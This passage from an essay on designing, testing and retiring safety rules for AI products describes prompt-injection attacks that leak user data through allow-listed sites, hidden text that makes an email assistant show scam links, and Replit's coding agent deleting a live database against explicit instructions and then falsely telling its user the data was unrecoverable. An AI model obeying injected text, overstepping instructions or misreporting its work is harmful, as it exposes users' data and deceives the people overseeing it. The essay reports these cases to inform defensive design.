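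| Architectural ban | The software gives the model no way to show a link by itself | Attackers can keep changing their methods until one works | Customers can no longer use the product for its main purpose |

OpenAI made its version of Willison's rule optional. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a setting that limits ChatGPT to stored copies of web pages and turns off agent mode and Deep Research, among other things. These limits make it harder for an attacker to extract private data, but OpenAI intends the setting only for people and organisations with sensitive data. OpenAI announced it with a weaker measure, "Elevated Risk" labels on some features. Willison praised Lockdown Mode because its limits don't depend on an AI system's judgment, but pointed out that its existence implies that ChatGPT's normal settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker.

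A strict default can fail if it interrupts people so often that they bypass it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent used to ask for approval before every file change and command. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

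The email company should choose an architectural ban and use a launch block to make sure every version includes it. Monitoring alone would often catch a scam too late, because a customer can lose money minutes after clicking. Testing alone would let a version through whenever the testers missed an attack that a scammer later found. The ban is easy to enforce, because the software that displays the assistant's answers can remove links whatever the model writes. The false phone number is harder to block, since customers often need a number from an email, so for now the company should make it a test item.

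### Exceptions and ownership

Exceptions to a rule need to be written as carefully as the rule itself. In *Unfinished-Bench*, agents most often broke a rule by using a procedure meant for exceptions when the normal route was blocked. This happened in 52 of the 178 cases that the researchers examined closely. One agent noted that a procedure was for re-sending payments that a bank had returned, then used it for something else.

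Attackers look for exceptions too. Several of the attacks that Willison describes got past a list of approved websites:

- Claude Cowork could contact only approved sites, but Anthropic's own site was on the list, and an attacker with an account there could use it to collect a victim's files.
- Salesforce's list still contained a web address whose registration had lapsed, so researchers registered it themselves.
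- Google's Antigravity approved a site that lets anyone collect incoming data.
- Claude's chat assistant could open only addresses that came from the user or from a search, with an exception for links on pages it had already opened. A researcher used that exception to extract a user's name, city and employer, and Anthropic then removed it.

The email company's list should therefore leave out any site where strangers can publish pages or collect data. Someone also has to check regularly who controls each approved site.

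Human approval, the main exception to Meta's rule, may be weaker still. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with a coding agent and replaced one request for approval with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the auto-mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful than they would be at work because they had nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic was promoting auto mode as the alternative. But Anthropic's real users also approve 97% of approval requests. If people checked an agent's actions no better than these testers did, an exception for human approval would let through about 86% of dangerous actions.

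People seem to pay more attention to some questions than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, though no doubt often for reasons other than safety. If a company relies on approval, it should ask rarely, and only about things the person can judge. Customers can't easily judge an unfamiliar web address, so the email company should not let them approve blocked links one by one, though they can still open the original message.

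The rule also needs an owner who can hold back a launch and pay for the check, so the head of the email product is a better choice than the head of the red team. But the head of the product also wants to launch on time, so the red team should see every exception. If the owner has never refused an exception, the company has probably chosen the wrong person or given that person the wrong incentives.

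### The finished rule

The company's rule might read as follows, with invented figures:

> No version of the email assistant that reads mail from outside the customer's organisation may go to customers, even in a trial, unless the display software removes every link from its answers. The software may keep a link only if the same address appears, character for character, in a message the customer received and leads to a site on the approved list. Links include buttons, images that load from the internet and any web address a customer can click. The rule does not prevent scams that use no link, such as a false phone number. We need the rule because text in a stranger's message made the assistant show a scammer's link in 62 of 400 attempts, though we do not yet know how often scammers use this method. The head of the email product owns the rule and may add a site to the list for up to 90 days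 after checking who controls it and whether strangers can publish or collect data there. The owner must send the reason to the red team, and the assistant may not grant exceptions. The company will review the rule on 1 June 2027 and remove it if the current study finds that these scams would cost less than $7,000 a month without it.

The two conditions for keeping a link stop different attacks. The approved list blocks links to the scammer's own site. The exact match stops the assistant from adding a customer's private information to the address of an approved site. The $7,000 is roughly the monthly loss at which the check in the earlier example would break even ($5,000/0.7, or about $7,100).

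An engineer can test this requirement without knowing how the model works, by giving the display software answers full of forbidden links and checking that it removes them all. The requirement would be wrong if customers needed most of the removed links. The company could find this out by counting how often customers open the original message to look for a link.

### Rules written within days of an incident

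Companies often have to write a rule much faster than this. In February 2023, early users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot found that it could become confused or rude in long conversations. Microsoft had noticed two-hour sessions in the first week. It then announced a limit of 5 turns (one question and one reply each) per conversation and 50 per day in *The new Bing & Edge*. Microsoft said in a follow-up, *The new Bing and Edge*, that it was responding to a small number of cases that its own testing would not usually have found.

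The limit was crude, because it ended harmless long conversations along with the bad ones. But Microsoft could enforce it in ordinary software and had some idea of how much it would disrupt users. Its records showed that the vast majority of users found their answer within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Users still complained, and Endicott reports in *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* that the limits rose to 6 and 60 within days.

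Microsoft kept relaxing the rule as it improved the chatbot. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* mentions a tagging system that helped the model keep track of who had said what. By 1 June the limits were 30 turns per conversation and 300 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. The original limit gave Microsoft time to work on the cause, and the company could loosen it by changing a number.

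Replit had to change the structure of its product after its coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, and Fortune (2025) reports that it held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent wrongly told him that he could not recover the data. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the database was for a demonstration app, but Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

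The agent could delete live data because Replit used the same database for testing and for the finished app. Within days its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that Replit would automatically separate the test and live databases, improve its tools for restoring data and add a planning-only mode. With separate databases, the agent cannot delete live data however badly it misreads an instruction. Few users would miss the old arrangement, since an agent rarely needs to change live data while building an app.

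In February 2026, Replit loosened one part of this separation by letting the agent read the live database (Replit, 2026), though according to its current documentation the agent still cannot modify it. The agent reads from a copy, so this change does not bring back the danger of deletion. But it may create another danger, because customers' records are private and can contain text that strangers wrote. An agent that reads them has two of Willison's three properties, and if it can also contact outside websites, it has all three. Before loosening a rule, a company should check for dangers other than the one the rule was written to prevent.

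Some changes can still reach the live database indirectly. If the agent changes the structure of the test database, for example by deleting a column, Replit makes the same change to the live one when the user publishes the app. Replit warns users about changes that could remove data and waits for their approval, so this protection depends on people reading the warning. This approval step is probably a stronger safeguard than the approvals in Anthropic's study, because publishing is less frequent than running a command and users can first try the change on a copy.

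Both companies acted quickly on very few cases, and neither rule seems to have been a mistake. Two examples prove little, but they suggest two kinds of quick rule. A company that doesn't understand the cause, as with Bing, can choose a limit that is easy to adjust. If the cause is a permission the system never needed, as with Replit, the company can remove that permission permanently.

### From a practitioners' list to a requirement

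A rule can also spread beyond the company that wrote it, usually through lists, standards and contracts. In an early example, the payment card industry's 2006 security standard, which card companies enforced through contracts, required developers to follow secure coding guidelines such as OWASP's. The ten kinds of flaw it listed closely matched OWASP's 2004 list of the most critical web risks. A shop that took card payments could therefore have to address those flaws, although OWASP had written its list to raise awareness.

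OWASP ranks prompt injection first in its separate list for applications that use language models. That ranking supports the claim that the danger is serious, but not any particular fix. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) cites it when proposing a filter that compares input with known patterns of attack. Attackers can defeat this by rewording their input, and the paper notes that false alarms could make the system less usable. It also recommends combining the filter with limits on the agent's tools, but a buyer who remembers only the ranking and the filter could easily miss this.

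Suppose a bank wants to buy the email assistant and asks whether it "addresses the OWASP risks". The company could truthfully answer yes because it has a filter, even if the filter stops few attacks. The bank would learn more if it required that the assistant never show a link that isn't on an approved list, and asked for the test results. OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard suits contracts better than its lists of risks, because it consists of requirements that a tester can check.

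NIST can turn practitioners' advice into a stronger obligation, because American federal agencies must choose their security measures from its catalogue, SP 800-53. In August 2025, NIST proposed versions of it adapted to AI systems, including agents that work alone or in groups. In January 2026, a NIST centre asked developers and security researchers for examples of threats to AI agents and of safeguards that work. If their answers shape the catalogue, agencies are likely to pass the resulting requirements on to their suppliers. Suppliers can't drop these requirements on their own when the evidence changes, so practitioners who answer NIST should explain what each safeguard is for and how they know it works.

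## Testing, reviewing and removing constraints

The email company's rule about links has a review date and a condition for removal. When the date arrives, somebody will probably object to removing the rule because the company cannot prove customers would be safe without it. The company could not prove that about a useless rule either, so the lack of proof does not show that the rule is useful.

### Why nobody can prove a rule unnecessary

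Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, traces the problem to a difference between failure and safety. Anyone can observe a break-in, but nobody can observe that a system will never have one. His argument has four steps:

1. Let *Y* be the set of all systems that will avoid bad outcomes. A break-in shows that a system is outside *Y*. Years without a break-in do not show that it is inside, because one may happen tomorrow.
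2. Let *X* be the set of systems that use some measure, such as passwords of at least eight characters. Calling the measure necessary means that every system in *Y* is also in *X*.
3. To refute this, someone would have to find a system that is in *Y* but not in *X*. Nobody can do so, because nobody can observe that a system is in *Y*.
4. Calling the measure sufficient means that every system in *X* is also in *Y*. A single break-in at a system that uses the measure refutes this.

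Evidence can show that a company has too few rules, but never that it has too many. Herley had used a six-character, lower-case password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but this does not refute the claim that a secure password needs eight characters.

A more modest claim, that a measure improves security, can be just as hard to refute. If a study finds that people with and without the measure fare equally well, its defenders can reply that the measure is a backup that helps only when other defenses fail, that attackers are using an easier route for now, or that the attack is too rare for the study to detect.

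Herley also warns against treating a measure that is enough to stop an attack as the only way to stop it. Suppose the company could prevent leaks by deleting every outside email after the assistant has read it, and could let staff investigate scams by keeping every outside email for a year. If it makes both measures compulsory, no design can comply. The company could avoid this by asking what each rule is for, since encrypting the emails might prevent leaks without deleting them.

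Password advice has come close to this. Using a different password for every account is enough to stop a theft at one site from exposing the others. But someone who does this for 100 accounts with fairly strong random passwords, and never writes them down, has to memorise 4,525 random bits, which Herley compares to learning the first 1,362 places of π.

### Clutter in workplaces and security departments

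Research on workplace safety suggests that rules do accumulate in this way. Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues (2026), in *Safety clutter*, build on work by Rae and colleagues, who in 2018 defined safety clutter as procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that do not make the work safer. Rae and colleagues described three ways it arises:

- Duplication: several activities do the same job.
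- Generalisation: a rule spreads beyond the work that needed it, as when office staff have to follow the protocols for high-risk field work.
- Over-specification: a simple practice acquires so much detail that it becomes a burden.

They also found that organisations add safety work more easily than they remove it, and that accidents often prompt them to add more but few events prompt them to remove any. In myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, Mohammed Ibrahim Shire of Griffith University says that in all the organisations his group studied, people could add a safety activity without evidence but needed strong evidence to remove one.

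Raheemy and colleagues held focus groups with 29 construction safety professionals and spent about 200 hours watching work at 11 building sites. One worker spent more than an hour and a half each morning on overlapping forms. One work permit needed signatures from four departments, only one of which had relevant oversight. The researchers conclude that clutter usually lies in how people carry out an activity. A company could therefore drop the other three signatures and keep the permit.

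This research is better evidence that clutter exists than that removing it is safe. Raheemy and colleagues relied on participants' opinions of what was useless and did not measure accidents. A worker who has never seen a rare accident may see no point in the step that prevents it. The Construction Safety Research Alliance's *Decluttering Safety* describes plans for field experiments that would measure what happens when companies remove clutter.

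Martijn Dekker, chief information security officer at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, applies the same concern to computer security in *Uncertainty in security* (2025). He calls the build-up of controls "cyber senescence". Executives who may be personally liable for a breach prefer to add controls, and for the reason Herley gives, they can seldom justify removing one. Dekker fears that the accumulated waste could eventually cause systems to collapse.

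One of Dekker's examples is the faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software that crashed about 8.5 million computers in 2024. The crash shows that a safeguard can itself do serious harm, but one bad update to a widely used product is not evidence that old, overlapping controls cause collapse. Dekker also does not measure in his lecture how many controls are waste.

### Replies to Herley

Schneier (2016), in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, calls the argument mostly true. He agrees that it is easier to demand that all air travellers take off their shoes for screening than to argue the reverse. But he points out that people can still estimate and compare what different measures cost and achieve, even if doing so is "often more of an art than a science". Herley agrees in the comments, and adds that comparison doesn't help if people can dismiss every disappointing result by saying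 that a sufficiently motivated attacker would make the measure necessary.

Schneier's reply is enough for most company decisions. The email company only needs to know whether the harm a rule prevents outweighs its drawbacks, not whether the rule is necessary. In *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025) attempt this kind of comparison for AI. They attack a service built on a language model, convert the results into estimated financial losses, and use those to compare layers of defence. Such estimates depend heavily on how often real attackers will try.

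Spring, Moore and Pym argue in *Practicing a Science of Security* that many complaints about security being unscientific assume an older philosophy of science that later scholars have largely modified or rejected. Researchers often abandon a claim because the evidence has made it improbable without strictly refuting it, and a company can drop a rule on the same grounds.

Comparing measures still requires data, and Herley and van Oorschot (2017), in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, found that security had collected little. They knew of no trials showing that people who followed various password practices, or who stayed alert for suspicious links, had better outcomes. (The hospital trial of phishing training came eight years later.) They recommend that people who defend a measure do four things:

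- measure outcomes, such as thefts, instead of whether people comply
- state the claim and its assumptions precisely enough that a result could contradict them
- look for evidence against the claim as well as for it
- aim to minimise the total of the harm and the cost of preventing it

The rule about mixing characters in passwords failed on all four counts. It dates to 1978, when Morris and Thompson recommended it, assuming people would respond with random-looking strings. They also recommended storing passwords in scrambled form, which was good advice but made it hard to check what people were choosing. Researchers didn't check until about three decades later.

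### Restating a rule as a prediction

In a 2017 IEEE interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*, Herley advises people to describe the evidence that would convince them they were wrong. If they can't, he sees a real problem with the policy. His paper adds that they should state the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. For example, a test of lifeboats has to involve a sinking ship.

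Suppose the email company has a second, older rule: "The assistant must show a warning with every outside email, because customers need to stay alert." No result could contradict this. The company might rewrite it as follows, with invented figures:

> Between 1 March and 31 May 2027, the warning will prevent at least 1 reply to a scam per 10,000 sessions, compared with showing no warning. A reply counts if staff who do not know whether the customer saw the warning judge the message to be a scam. The test is valid only if at least 50 per 10,000 sessions include a scam message. The company will remove the warning if the 95% confidence interval for its benefit lies entirely below 1 prevented reply per 10,000 sessions.

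The prediction needs a time limit because "customers will eventually fall for a scam without the warning" can never turn out false. The condition about scam messages rules out a test in which both groups do well because nobody sent them any.

The company can choose the minimum benefit by considering how much of customers' time the warning takes. If the warning takes two seconds to read, customers spend about five and a half hours reading it over 10,000 sessions. Preventing one reply in those sessions is therefore worthwhile only if a reply does more harm than the loss of those hours.

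### A removal trial

To test the prediction, the company would randomly choose some customers to stop seeing the warning. Suppose customers reply to scams in 1 of 10,000 sessions with the warning and 2 of 10,000 without it. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power), and no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none. The standard formula for the number of sessions in each group is

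*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.0001 and 0.0002, *n* is about 235,000. The company should expect about 24 replies in the group with the warning and 47 in the group without it.

Smaller benefits are much harder to detect. If the warning reduced the rate only from 2 to 1.5 per 10,000 sessions, each group would need about 1.1 million sessions.

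The table shows what the company should do after three possible results, with 235,000 sessions in each group.

| Replies with warning | Replies without warning | Replies prevented per 10,000 sessions (95% interval) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 47 | 0.3 to 1.7 | Keep the warning |
| 24 | 35 | −0.2 to 1.1 | Extend the trial |
| 24 | 24 | −0.6 to 0.6 | Remove the warning |

In the middle case, the interval still includes a benefit large enough to justify the warning, so the lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't show that the warning does nothing. In the last case, the warning may still help a little, but not enough to be worth customers' time.

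The formula also treats sessions as independent, which they are not if some customers are much more gullible than others. The company should assign all of a customer's sessions to the same group and collect somewhat more data. With 20 sessions per customer and a correlation of 0.01 between sessions from the same customer, each group would need about 280,000 sessions.

A bigger weakness is that scammers may not notice a small trial. If most customers still see the warning, scammers have little reason to change their methods for the few who don't. Replies could therefore rise after the company removes the warning for everyone, even if the trial found no difference.

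### When a trial is the wrong test

For a harm a thousand times rarer, with rates of 1 and 2 in 10 million sessions, the formula gives about 235 million sessions per group. The number of incidents stays the same, at about 24 with the rule and 47 without it. A trial to detect a doubling of the rate therefore needs around 70 incidents, however rare they are. That many incidents would be tolerable if each were a reply to a scam, but not if each were the theft of a hospital's patient records.

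A removal trial would be unethical if:

- one incident could do severe or permanent harm
- the company already has good evidence that the rule prevents substantial harm
- the harm would fall on people who have not agreed to take part, such as those whose private messages are in a customer's inbox
- the trial is too small to settle the question, so participants would take a risk for nothing
- the company could not detect the harm in time to stop

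In these cases the company should rely on its red team, which can cause failures on purpose in a copy of the system that contains no real customer data. To find out whether the ban on links is still useful, the testers turn it off in the copy, send the hidden-text attack and see whether anything else stops the attack. To test a backup, they disable the main safeguard first.

*Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) recommends that researchers make such attempts routinely. They should look for an attack that succeeds despite a defence, repair both the system and the defence, and then look for the next attack. The paper argues that good performance on a benchmark never shows that a defence works in general.

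These tests can justify removing a rule if another safeguard now stops thousands of varied attempts at the same attack. But a laboratory test cannot show how often criminals will attempt it. For a severe harm, the company should therefore remove a rule only if the remaining safeguards stop testers who know how those safeguards work.

### Review dates and missed reviews

A review date should depend on how soon the evidence may go out of date. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that outside reviewers ask how long a safety argument stays valid and why. Its reason is that AI developers are working to add many of the abilities that could undermine the argument.

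A fixed review date is not enough if the system changes before then. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a safety claim about a coding agent. The claim is valid for three months, and only for a particular model version, set of permissions and surrounding software. A change to any of these requires a new evaluation, and until that is complete, the agent may propose code changes but not merge them into the product. The email company could likewise review its link rule on 1 June 2027, or earlier if it changes the model or gives the assistant new permissions.

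The company also has to decide what happens if nobody does the review. If the rule lapses, someone who dislikes it can get rid of it by doing nothing, but if it continues, it can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. The better choice depends on which mistake would do more harm. The warning could lapse 30 days after a missed review, because the likely result is a few more replies to scams. The ban on links should stay in force, but the head of the email product should be unable to launch a new version until the review is complete, so that the person with the most power over the review has a reason to finish it.

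The review itself needs more than a check that people obey the rule. ISC2's *How purpose and velocity expose compliance theatre* (2026) suggests four questions:

- Can the people it constrains explain which failure it prevents?
- Does obeying it cost less than working around it?
- Does the company treat exceptions as a sign that the rule needs redesigning?
- Does enforcing it take less effort over time?

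If an engineer can't explain a rule, that is a reason to investigate before deciding whether to remove it, because the engineer may only need a better explanation.

Whatever the company decides, it should keep a record of the old wording and the reason for the change. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes in AI developers' safety frameworks, compares earlier and later texts. In an early version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment if it could not meet its own safety requirements in time. In a later version, it promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Someone who read only the later version would not know that Anthropic had committed to pause. Anthropic published its reasons when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, so outsiders could at least dispute them.

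### Logs and staged removal

Staff can check whether the danger a rule targets still exists by reviewing a log of what the rule blocked. Suppose the email company's software removes 50,000 links in a month, and 5 of a random 500 that staff examine lead to scams. The rule probably stopped about 500 scam links that month, though the 95% confidence interval runs from about 160 to 1,200. It also removed around 49,500 harmless links. If most of those led to a few well-known sites, the company could add those sites to the approved list and keep the rest of the rule.

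The log does not show how many customers would have clicked on the scam links, or how many scammers gave up because of the rule. It may also contain private information, so the company should delete the entries once staff have checked them.

If a review favours removing a rule, the company can do so in stages. It might remove the warning for 10% of customers, then half, then all of them, with a month between steps. The software should keep recording which emails would have had a warning. The company should decide beforehand what would make it restore the rule. If customers reply to scams in 1 of 10,000 sessions, a million sessions a month should produce about 100 replies, and chance alone would seldom push the number above 120. A rise to 150 would be a clear reason to bring the warning back. Scammers may take time to adapt, so the company should monitor the number of replies for several months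 after the last stage.

Staged removal works only for harm that the company can detect and stop. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* notes that suspending a coding agent does not fix faulty code in products that have already shipped. Restoring a rule cannot recover a stolen file either.

### Removing a rule because it worked

People may also remove a rule because nothing has gone wrong since they adopted it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's observation that controls often degrade as organisations become complacent in the absence of failures.

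A year without incidents is weaker evidence that a danger isn't real than it seems, and the evidence gets weaker the better the rule works. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is real, and that a real danger would cause an average of ten incidents a year without the rule. If the rule prevents 90% of them, an average of one a year would remain, and the chance of a year with none would be about 37%. After such a year, the company should lower its estimate that the danger is real from 50% to 27%. If the rule prevents 99%, the chance of a year without incidents is about 90% even if the danger is real, so the estimate should fall only to about 48%.

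Before removing a rule after a quiet period, the company should check its log for blocked attacks and have testers try the attack in the laboratory with the rule turned off.

| | The log shows real attacks | The log shows none |
|---|---|---|
| The attack works without the rule | Keep the rule | Find out whether similar products without the rule have been attacked |
| The attack fails without the rule | Vary the attack, then remove the rule in stages if other safeguards still stop it | Vary the attack, then remove the rule if it still fails |

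The hardest case is an attack that still works but never appears in the log. The rule may have deterred scammers, or they may never have been interested. The company cannot tell which from its own records, but a competitor whose assistant still shows links may already know whether scammers exploit them.
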